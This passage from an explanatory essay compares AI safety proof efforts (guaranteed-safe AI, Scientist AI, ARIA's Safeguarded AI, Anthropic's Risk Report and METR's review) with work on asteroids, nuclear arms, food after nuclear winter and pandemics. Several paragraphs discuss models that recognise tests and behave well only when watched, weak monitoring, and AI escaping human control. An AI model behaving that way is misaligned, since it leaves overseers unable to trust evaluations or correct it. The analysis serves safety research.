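A complete statement of everything people might want would be about as hard to write as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, but a narrow system doesn't need one. The specification for a self-driving car can consist of traffic rules and a ban on collisions. General-purpose systems still have this problem, since verifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a formal definition of harm and a model of what people do with the advice.

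### A controller for a power grid

A simplified power grid shows how the parts fit together. Britain's grid runs at about 50 hertz. The frequency falls when people use more power than the generators supply, and rises when they use less. Suppose that a neural network controls a large set of batteries and corrects the frequency once a second. Let x be the distance from 50 hertz, u the network's correction, and w the effect of changes in supply and demand during that second. The world model is

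*next x = x − u + w*

together with the assumption that w is never larger than 0.1 hertz in either direction. The specification is that x must always stay within 0.5 hertz of zero.

A verification tool now has to prove only that x − u lies between −0.4 and 0.4 for every x between −0.5 and 0.5. This is easy because the network here has a single input. The disturbance can add at most 0.1 hertz, so if the frequency is within its limits now, it will be within them a second later, and the same argument applies to every second after that. One small calculation therefore covers all future time, which no amount of testing could do, and nobody needs to know why the network outputs the corrections it does.

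The proof no longer applies if the assumption about w is false. If a power station shuts down and moves the frequency by 0.3 hertz in a second, x can reach 0.7, even though the theorem is still true. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the guarantee holds for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and a one-in-a-million chance of error, that lower bound is about 92 percent for a day and almost zero for a year. Yudkowsky had hoped to use proof to avoid this multiplication of small risks. Proof does avoid it for the reasoning inside the computer, but the risk of error in the world model still accumulates.

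For this reason the design includes a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens. If they differ, a simpler backup controller takes over. In the grid, it might cut off some customers to prevent a general blackout. Shutting the whole system down would be wrong, like switching off the controller of a moving car. The backup needs its own proof, based on weaker assumptions. A superintelligence with a faulty model of human society would also need a backup, and nobody has described one that would work.

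### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) went much further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that building AI to obey provable requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled general AI, because even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible. In their view, people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely and then define limits on what may happen in them. Under their plan, chips would run only programs that come with a safety proof, and DNA synthesis machines would not make dangerous sequences. These safeguards are meant to stop a terrorist at every stage of using an AI to design and release a virus.

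Critics reply that mathematicians prove things about symbols, and that nobody has produced a comparable guarantee for any physical machine. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. They proved that the design contained no logical errors of certain kinds, but not that the rover would land or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20 percent of the failure risk to software. If that is right, perfect software would still leave about 80 percent of the risk.

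Biology is harder still. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which contains about two billion atoms. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Predicting from first principles whether a new virus would make people ill might require simulating years of a whole body's life. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic estimated that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

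Even with a perfect knowledge of physics, a prediction would also need the starting conditions. No one has a complete record of one person's cells, let alone of what everyone who reads a chatbot's answer believes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They write that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics, so people would have to infer them from data and allow for uncertainty.

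Their main reply is that a model can be vague and still useful. A self-driving car can avoid a pedestrian without predicting where they will go, by assuming they might move in any direction at up to running speed and keeping clear of everywhere they could reach. Similarly, a DNA synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that isn't on an approved list, and this could be proved without simulating bodies. But someone still has to know which sequences belong on the list. And although a vaguer model makes the guarantee more trustworthy, it also makes the system less useful. A short list, for example, would prevent a great deal of useful research.

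They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can learn from failed attempts, whereas a defender who wants a guarantee has to cover every plan. A world model accurate enough for an attack could still be useless for guaranteeing safety.

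Defenders make a stronger argument when they say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit enough for a regulator to challenge. This is a good reason to write world models, but it doesn't justify calling the result a guarantee about the world. Defenders add that engineers have rarely used formal methods because proofs took so much work, and that AI is now making proofs easier. That will help with software and chips, where the designer knows all the rules, but less with biology and politics, where the rules aren't known.

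### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and a co-author of the guaranteed-safe proposal, has suggested a way to work with uncertain models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would produce theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research or to judge whether another AI's proposed action was too dangerous to allow.

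A natural way to judge an action is to average the probability of harm over all the theories, giving more weight to the likelier ones. This fails if the true theory predicts harm but currently looks unlikely, because it then barely affects the average. An earlier paper that Bengio co-wrote, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), proves a limit on how badly this can go wrong.

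Suppose the AI starts by giving the true theory probability p and updates all its probabilities correctly as it observes the world. Let δ be the small chance of failure that people will accept. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δp. The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's probability, which does not rise on average from one step to the next when the true theory is generating the observations. By a standard theorem, such a quantity has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value.

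A rule for blocking actions can therefore use the highest probability of harm given by any of the theories whose current probability is at least δp. Unless the δ chance of failure has occurred, the true theory is one of these, so the real probability of harm is no higher than that figure.

For example, if p is one in a thousand and δ is 1 percent, the AI has to consult every theory with a probability of at least one in 100,000. If one of them gives a proposed action a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, the rule treats the risk as 30 percent, even if the average across all theories is almost zero.

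This is a real theorem about safety under uncertainty, and it doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the bound gives no protection unless the true theory is on the list. People also have to guess p without knowing which theory is true. A lower guess is safer but keeps more theories, and among thousands of unlikely theories there will often be one that predicts disaster, so the AI might block nearly everything. An exact calculation over all plausible theories would take far too much computing, so a neural network would have to approximate it, and the theorem doesn't cover the network's mistakes. People would also still have to define harm, just as they have to supply the goal for the tiling theorems.

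### What undecidability rules out

Other critics think that proofs of AI safety are impossible in principle, and often cite results about the limits of computation. The most relevant is Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

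No detector can correctly identify every harmful program. If one could, then for any program P, we could build a new program that runs P in isolation and then does something harmful only if P finishes. The new program would be harmful exactly when P finishes, so testing it with the detector would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

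So nobody can build an inspector that gives a correct verdict on every possible AI. That is a serious limit for a regulator who has to accept whatever programs people submit. But the theorem leaves several useful things open:

- People can prove that a particular program is safe. The program "print 7 and stop" is an easy example.
- An inspector can answer "safe" or "don't know", and a regulator can forbid everything in the second group. Such an inspector never approves a harmful program, though it will reject some harmless ones.
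- A regulator can require developers to supply the proof. Checking a finished proof is a routine calculation, even when no general method could have found it.
- Designers can write programs in restricted languages in which every program finishes, or in which the important properties are easy to check.

A single pass through a neural network is a calculation of fixed length, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. A tool could in principle check every possible input, but this would take too long. The theorem becomes relevant when software runs the network in a loop and gives it memory with no fixed limit.

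In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Sawsan Haider argues from incompleteness, incomputability and other limits that complete control of a superintelligence is unattainable. Haider defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. Including full predictability makes the conclusion easier to reach, but safety doesn't require it. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's next move without running the program or playing equally well, but a programmer can prove that the move will be legal.

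*On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, collects more practical doubts. It quotes Goertzel, who had already challenged MIRI on this point, as saying that a proof's relevance "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues answer that present theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can forbid the AI to create extraordinary ones. Goertzel also suspected that any AI someone could prove safe would need an infeasible amount of computing, and no theorem settles whether he is right. The logical results show that some programs will always escape analysis, but not that a useful and friendly AI has to be one of them. However, a designer who starts with a huge trained network has little freedom left to choose a program that is easy to check.

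### Britain's attempt

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed-safe proposal, and is due to end in late 2027. At first, ARIA wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped to offer guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power stations and passenger aircraft. One group of teams would build the mathematical tools, a second would train AI to use them, and a third would try them on real systems such as energy grids.

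In November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled the second part, shortly before applications closed. He said in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that he would probably have chosen no teams. AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help. The £18 million for this work went to the mathematical tools instead.

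The programme then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved towards cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, one reason was that rapid progress had refuted its hypothesis that the riskiest AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only if developers of dangerous AI agree to use it. Nora Ammann, who had by then taken over as director while Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser, writes in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on such a system had become less likely.

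So the programme has shifted its main aim from putting a powerful AI behind a proof checker to having large numbers of AI agents produce verified software, hardware and control systems, so that society can better withstand attacks. There is good evidence that this can work on a small scale. About a decade ago, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA built systems from verified components, including an operating system core called seL4, and installed them in vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The verified components held up when expert attackers tried to break in. They were small, though, and the effort of proving a system correct used to grow steeply with its size. Dalrymple's favourite demonstration for the new plan was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and similar infrastructure.

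Results on physical systems are modest so far. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the chains, and is now working with industrial partners. The May 2026 plan is still to attempt controllers for energy and transport as the tools mature.

The new direction also leaves the original problem unsolved. Verified software would make it harder for a hostile AI to break into a power station, but it wouldn't give that AI better aims. Ammann lists how much the programme can rely on AI agents as an open question, since that depends on how well aligned they are.

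### The Riemann hypothesis and the price of a proof

In a 2001 story by Yudkowsky, an AI told to solve the Riemann hypothesis destroys the solar system in the process. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

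No one could have refereed that proof in a lifetime of ordinary reading, but computers did most of the checking within a day. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independent checking program got through the full proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result after establishing that the formal statement was correct, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several separate checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false result, assuming the usual foundations of mathematics. This matters because a logical bug had been found in Lean itself earlier in the year.

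People trusted the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis before they understood it. Michael Rubinstein has been writing a readable account with the help of several AI systems (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), and his second draft ran to 265 pages and still assumed thirteen steps. Supporters of provable safety have always needed it to be possible to trust a proof before understanding it, because a superhuman AI will probably produce arguments that no human can follow.

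*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now formally verify their own papers. If somebody gave today's models a precise theorem about self-modifying agents, of the kind that Löb's theorem made difficult, finding the proof might no longer be the slow part.

Choosing the right theorem is still hard. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, gives a small example. A formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is at least 3, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

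Larger statements are harder to inspect. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Lean's trusted library. The AI company Axiom has a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of those 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

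The Riemann hypothesis didn't have this problem because mathematicians have agreed on what it means since 1859. Its formal statement takes a few lines and was already in the library, where experts had examined it. The proof still took 167 years. For friendly AI, the proof might come quickly once somebody had formally stated what to prove.

There is also less protection against a bad statement in AI safety than in mathematics. Mathematicians would soon have got stuck on the faulty version of Fermat's theorem, because nobody can prove something false. But leaving something out of a safety specification usually makes the proof easier. A designer who forgets to mention hospitals in the specification for a power grid will get a valid proof sooner, and a proof checker won't detect the omission. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving,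 and part of ARIA's programme aims to help people examine them. AI can help with this too, for instance by searching for situations that meet a specification but that people would hate, though somebody still has to recognise those situations as bad.

### What developers do instead

No leading AI company offers a proof that its models are safe. One of the most detailed alternatives is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which argues in eight main claims that misalignment in the company's models poses a low risk of catastrophic harm. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects everything they do and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly,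 a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

Using several arguments is sensible, as Ord and colleagues recommended for particle colliders, but these arguments can share a weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could make tests of both its behaviour and its abilities misleading.

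METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

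The review also has limits. The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A proof about a fixed system, such as the grid controller, stays valid as long as its assumptions hold. If the grid's frequency leaves its limits, an engineer can go through a short list of assumptions and find the false one. The risk report covers a far more important system, but its conclusion depends on many judgements on which informed people differ. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted that conclusion while doubting much of the argument, and their own reason for accepting it will weaken as models become more capable.

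Better measurement could narrow the gap without a proof, but it is at an early stage. In September 2026, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies report how their models score on alignment tests, but Cotra finds it hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to pass them. It is difficult to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

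## What does work on other catastrophic risks involve?

Critics who wanted to spend the money on asteroids, pandemics or nuclear war assumed that people working on those risks know what to do and can tell whether they are succeeding. That is largely true of asteroids. Astronomers know roughly how many they still have to find, and engineers have tested a way to deflect one. Engineers also know how to dismantle nuclear warheads, but governments have to agree to it. Engineered diseases are difficult because their makers can change them to get round defences.

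In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), Shulman, who co-wrote the 2010 paper on AI risk, drew a similar contrast between asteroids and nuclear weapons. He said that lobbying governments about asteroids had worked very well, because they only had to put more money into known methods and bad policy couldn't make the danger worse. With nuclear weapons, governments already spent billions of dollars a year, so extra money might achieve less, and some policies could backfire. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro had warned in 1994, however, that technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

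### Asteroids

In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. An object of that size could devastate a region. NASA missed the deadline, but the target still makes progress easy to follow. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) gives the counts from which these shares follow:

| Size | Found | Estimated number left | Share found |
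|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 874 | 50 | 95% |
| Over 140 m | 11,373 | 14,000 | 45% |

The shares are inexact because astronomers have to estimate how many asteroids they have not seen. A 2011 estimate put the number of asteroids over 1 kilometre at 981, but *NEOMOD 3* (2024) puts it at 830, give or take 60. Astronomers have found 89 percent of these large asteroids if the older figure is right, and practically all if the newer one is. Most of the uncertainty comes from how much light asteroids reflect, since a small bright one can look the same as a large dark one. NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, gave a slightly lower share for the 140-metre class in February 2026, about 40 percent of roughly 25,000, according to The Washington Times (2026).

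The next step is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that can detect dark asteroids by their heat. NASA (2026) plans to launch it no earlier than September 2027. Grav (2023) calculated in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* that a five-year survey would raise the share of 140-metre-class asteroids found from 38 percent to about 76 percent. Reaching 90 percent should take 10 to 12 years of operation, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). If the telescope launches as planned, NASA would meet its 90 percent target in about 2037 to 2040, almost twenty years late.

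Budget limits forced NASA to replan the telescope in 2022, which raised its expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and moved the projected launch from 2026 to 2028. Scientific problems contributed little to the delay. The team has since recovered several months, but NASA's Office of Inspector General still lists staffing, organisation and resources as the most likely causes of further delay.

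Work on asteroid risk includes testing ways to deflect an asteroid on course for the Earth. On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 metres wide that circles a larger one, Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth, but they made a good target because astronomers can time Dimorphos's orbit very accurately. Each orbit took about 11 hours and 55 minutes before the impact. If Dimorphos had simply absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, the orbit would have become about 7 minutes shorter. Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, reported that it became 33 minutes shorter, with an uncertainty of 1 minute.

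Most of the extra push came from debris. Rock and dust flew back off the surface and drove the asteroid forwards, much as exhaust drives a rocket. Researchers describe the effect with a number called β:

*β = momentum the asteroid gains ÷ momentum the spacecraft brings*

With no debris, β would be 1. For DART it was between 2.2 and 4.9, according to *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025). The range is wide because calculating the asteroid's change in momentum requires its mass. Astronomers knew how much its velocity had changed but had to guess its density, and so its mass.

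The European Space Agency's Hera probe reached the pair in late 2026 and should narrow the range. The impact turned one whole side of Dimorphos into a flattened crater, pictured in ESA's *Hera’s asteroid shows its crater face* (2026). Greenwood's *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (2026) describes two other surprises: Dimorphos is tumbling wildly, and hundreds of boulders are moving around the two asteroids. These details matter for a real deflection because an asteroid made of different material might throw off less debris and need a much heavier spacecraft, or several.

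Early warning matters even more. A push that changes an asteroid's speed by 1 centimetre per second moves it about 3,150 kilometres in ten years and 6,300 kilometres, roughly the Earth's radius, in twenty. With one year's warning, a 6,300-kilometre shift takes a push twenty times as strong. Orbital effects usually increase the shift, and can roughly triple it if the push is along the asteroid's direction of travel. We would have the least warning of an impact from the undiscovered half of the 140-metre class. Although a deflection test has succeeded, officials said in February 2026 that humanity had no means of deflection ready to use.

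Objects about 1 kilometre across or larger matter most for a comparison with friendly AI, because only they could plausibly cause a worldwide catastrophe. Astronomers have found nearly all of them. NASA knows of no asteroid larger than 140 metres with a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next hundred years. Finishing the survey is well worth doing, but it would mostly protect cities and regions. It can reduce the risk of human extinction from impacts very little, because so little of that risk is left.

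### Nuclear weapons

Countries have already dismantled most of the nuclear weapons they have built. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that it had 12,187 in January 2026.

The best example of this work is Cooperative Threat Reduction, a programme that the American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar started in 1991 as the Soviet Union was breaking up. The United States paid for workers in the former Soviet republics to deactivate more than 7,000 warheads, cut up missiles and bombers, destroy silos and guard what remained. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all the nuclear weapons on their territory to Russia. Under a separate agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium into fuel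 for American power stations. People could plan all this work and count the results, much as astronomers count asteroids. Although no technical problem had come up, Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and stopped most of the remaining cooperation the next year, after it annexed Crimea.

Today the total is still falling slightly, but only because Russia and the United States are taking apart warheads that they had already retired. The figures in SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026) separate the two groups:

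| Warheads | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In military stockpiles, available for use | 9,614 | 9,745 | +131 |
| Retired | 2,627 | 2,442 | −185 |
| Total | 12,241 | 12,187 | −54 |

Russia accounts for 91 of the additional usable warheads, China for 20, and India and North Korea for 10 each. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) also puts the rise at about 130. SIPRI expects the total to start rising too, because countries are dismantling weapons more slowly and deploying new ones faster.

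Most of the treaties that limited these weapons are gone. New START, the last agreement that capped American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May, for the third time in a row, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document at their review conference. President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) explains that China objects because its arsenal is much smaller. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads, and that even 1,000 by 2030 would be only about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile.

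The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in November 2026. Afterwards Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for speaking of a renewed arms control dialogue, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026). But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported in December that the three countries plan to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Such talks can cover warnings before missile tests, better communication in a crisis, or taking missiles off high alert. SIPRI counts between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads on high alert. These measures may be easier to agree on because they don't require any country to dismantle warheads.

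The number of warheads is a flawed measure of success in reducing nuclear risk. A country with few weapons on high alert and poor information about its rival might be more likely to start a war by mistake than one with many weapons in storage. In May 2025 India, which has about 180 warheads, attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. Nobody knows how much that episode added to the danger, and a count of weapons would not reflect it.

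Shulman's warning about policies that backfire also applies here. The United States is planning a missile defence system called Golden Dome, estimated to cost $1.2 trillion. If it worked perfectly, it would save a huge number of lives, but an opponent who fears losing the ability to retaliate can build more missiles, or missiles that are harder to stop. North Korea already tests manoeuvrable missiles designed to evade defences. An outside funder of research on such a policy may not know whether the result will make war more or less likely.

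### Food without sunlight

Work on nuclear risk can also reduce the harm from a war that isn't prevented. Soot from burning cities could reach the upper atmosphere and dim the sun for years. In 2022 a team led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated in *Nature Food* that more than 5 billion people could die of hunger after a war between the United States and Russia. Other researchers dispute how much soot would rise so high. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a smaller war and found that far less soot would rise that high. A very large volcanic eruption could also dim the sun. Tambora, in Indonesia, erupted in 1815 and ruined harvests in Europe and North America the following summer.

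Storing food is the simplest protection. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) lists bigger food stockpiles among the measures that would help against many kinds of unexpected shocks. But the world's cereal stocks cover only about four months of normal use, and storing enough for several years would be very expensive and would raise food prices while governments built up the stocks.

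The engineer David Denkenberger and others have therefore worked on "resilient foods", which people could produce in large amounts with little sunlight. Farmers could move cold-tolerant crops such as potatoes towards the tropics. Factories could use enzymes to turn wood fibre into sugar, and existing paper mills have much of the equipment. Bacteria can grow on natural gas, methanol or hydrogen and be dried into a protein powder. Seaweed needs relatively little light and grows quickly. A 2024 modelling study by Florian Ulrich Jehn and colleagues found that seaweed farms in tropical oceans could expand to produce the equivalent of 45 percent of the world's food needs in 9 to 14 months. People could eat only part of that directly because seaweed contains so much iodine, and the rest would go to animal feed and fuel.

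Individual foods have been produced outside the laboratory. In the 1980s Imperial Chemical Industries ran a British plant designed to make tens of thousands of tonnes of bacterial protein a year from methanol, and sold the protein as animal feed. The plant closed because soya was cheaper, which would not matter in a famine. In 2024 Solar Foods opened a factory in Finland that grows bacteria on hydrogen and can make 160 tonnes of powder a year. If the powder is about 65 percent protein and an adult needs 50 grams of protein a day, that is enough protein for fewer than 6,000 people.

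The pilots show that the foods can be made, but a disaster plan depends on making them quickly. Engineers would have to convert hundreds of factories within months, perhaps with damaged power grids and little trade, and nobody has rehearsed this on a large scale. The most useful measure of success would be how many calories per person a country could produce six or twelve months after the sun dimmed. Governments could test parts of this by, for example, timing the conversion of one paper mill. Even a technically good plan could fail if countries with food refused to export it.

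The main obstacle is that nobody earns money from a food needed only after a catastrophe. Seth Baum, co-founder of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, suggested to Open Philanthropy that governments are more likely to prepare if the measures also help with ordinary disasters such as droughts. This makes sense for grain stores, but it is harder to find an everyday use for a plan to turn paper mills into sugar factories.

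### Pandemics

Smallpox eradication is perhaps the greatest success of any programme against a global danger. The disease killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization resolved to eradicate it in 1959 but made little progress until it began a more intensive campaign in 1967, when smallpox still infected 10 to 15 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The intensive campaign cost about $300 million, of which the affected countries paid roughly two-thirds.

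Part of its success came from a change of method. If each patient infects R others on average, an epidemic dies out once more than 1 − 1/R of the population is immune. If R is 5, that means vaccinating 80 percent of people everywhere, which is very hard in poor and remote areas. Instead, health workers looked for every case, isolated the patient, and vaccinated the people nearby. This stopped each chain of infection without vaccinating 80 percent of the population.

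Smallpox was also unusually well suited to eradication. It infected only humans, so no animals could carry it. Nearly everyone who had it developed an obvious rash, and the vaccine gave long-lasting protection. Polio often causes no symptoms, and the campaign to eradicate it, which began in 1988, has still not finished. Eradication has a clear measure of success, no cases anywhere, but it works only for known diseases with suitable traits.

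Someone who designs a disease can avoid those weaknesses. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who defected in 1992, the Soviet Union secretly made smallpox by the tonne after the world had stopped vaccinating against it. The country had signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons but has no inspectors. Eradication also may not last. By 2017 a Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post for about $100,000.

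The defences that researchers are now working on therefore have to cope with diseases that nobody has seen yet.

**Surveillance.** Laboratories can read all the genetic material in sewage and look for any sequence that is spreading quickly, without knowing in advance what they are looking for. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak 15 days sooner means finding it when it is 32 times smaller.

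**Vaccines.** Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine in March, and Britain authorised its first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days after the genome appeared. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccines, wants to cut this to 100 days. Since designing the vaccine took only days, the time has to be saved in trials and manufacturing. Researchers can do some of that work before an outbreak, using prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses.

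**Clean air.** In a well-mixed room, going from 2 changes of clean air an hour to 12 cuts the amount of virus in the air to a sixth. Filters can do this, and so can lamps that emit far-ultraviolet light, which kills microbes but barely penetrates human skin. In a room-sized chamber in Leeds in 2022, such lamps removed about 98 percent of airborne bacteria within minutes. They also produce some ozone, and there is less evidence about how many infections they prevent in real buildings. Their great advantage is that an attacker cannot easily design an airborne virus to survive them.

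**Control of DNA synthesis.** Many companies that make DNA to order check each customer's identity and compare the order with known dangerous sequences. In most countries this screening is voluntary, so a buyer can look for a company that doesn't do it. Screening also has to change as people find new ways to evade it. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI to redesign the genes for known toxins so that they no longer resembled the originals, and found that screening software missed many of them. The software companies issued a fix, but it still missed about 3 percent of the versions most likely to work as toxins.

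Politics has also weakened these defences. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but they postponed negotiating the hardest part, which is how countries share samples of new diseases and the vaccines made from them. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the kind that had been quickest to design in 2020. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

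### Where friendly AI fits

Friendly AI has something in common with all of these problems. The halt to AI development that MIRI now wants resembles arms control, because everyone understands what stopping would mean and the obstacle is getting rivals to agree. Testing AI models resembles DNA screening, because a system that recognises tests could pass them without being safe, and developers release new systems before anyone fully understands the old ones. But friendly AI has no equivalent of DART, since researchers have not tested a small version of the finished method that they could simply enlarge.

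As multifoliaterose complained, friendly AI has no defined tasks to start on, whereas an astronomer can search for asteroids and a chemist can test a protein powder. The difference is much smaller for the final goal, because people working on the other risks can measure their progress and still be unable to show that the world is safe.

| Problem | Usual measure of progress | What the measure leaves out |
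|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Share of objects over 140 m found | Smaller objects, and comets that arrive with little warning |
| Nuclear war | Number of warheads | How likely anyone is to use them |
| Loss of sunlight | Calories that emergency methods could supply | Whether countries would share food |
| Engineered pandemics | Days until detection or a vaccine | Diseases that nobody has made yet |
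| Friendly AI | Results of tests, or a proof if somebody could state the theorem | Whether the tests or the theorem capture what people care about |

Nobody can prove that the world is safe from nuclear war, either. The rule about tests without a failure applies here. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. If the risk were the same every year, that record would show with 95 percent confidence only that the risk is below about 3.7 percent a year. A risk of that size would make a nuclear war more likely than not within two decades. A proof of safety would be no easier to find, because it would have to cover the decisions of frightened leaders with bad information. For engineered disease, it would have to cover every pathogen that someone might invent.

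Funders were no better informed about the other risks in 2014, when Open Philanthropy wrote that it had no strong understanding of how extra money for general work on global catastrophes would reduce the risk. So it is unfair to reject friendly AI research merely because nobody can prove that it would make the world safe. Asteroid detection comes much closer to that standard than anything else on the list, and most of the work of finding asteroids large enough to threaten human existence is already done.

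A more important difference is that partial success in friendly AI research may be worth little. Finding half of the dangerous asteroids removes roughly half of the danger of a surprise impact, and a vaccine that arrives after 200 days instead of 326 still saves many people. If safety comes in degrees, which Yudkowsky doubted, friendly AI research is like work on pandemics, where several imperfect defences together can prevent a disaster. If it doesn't, the research might achieve almost nothing until the problem is nearly solved.

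Survivors would also have better prospects in a nuclear winter than in a catastrophe caused by AI. Shulman pointed out in 2013 that a nuclear winter becomes less deadly with time and allows recovery, whereas an AI causing a catastrophe would become more capable. Survivors with enough food for five or ten dark years could plant crops again. No one has suggested a comparable stockpile for outlasting a hostile superintelligence.

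## How much money goes to each risk, and how do funders decide?

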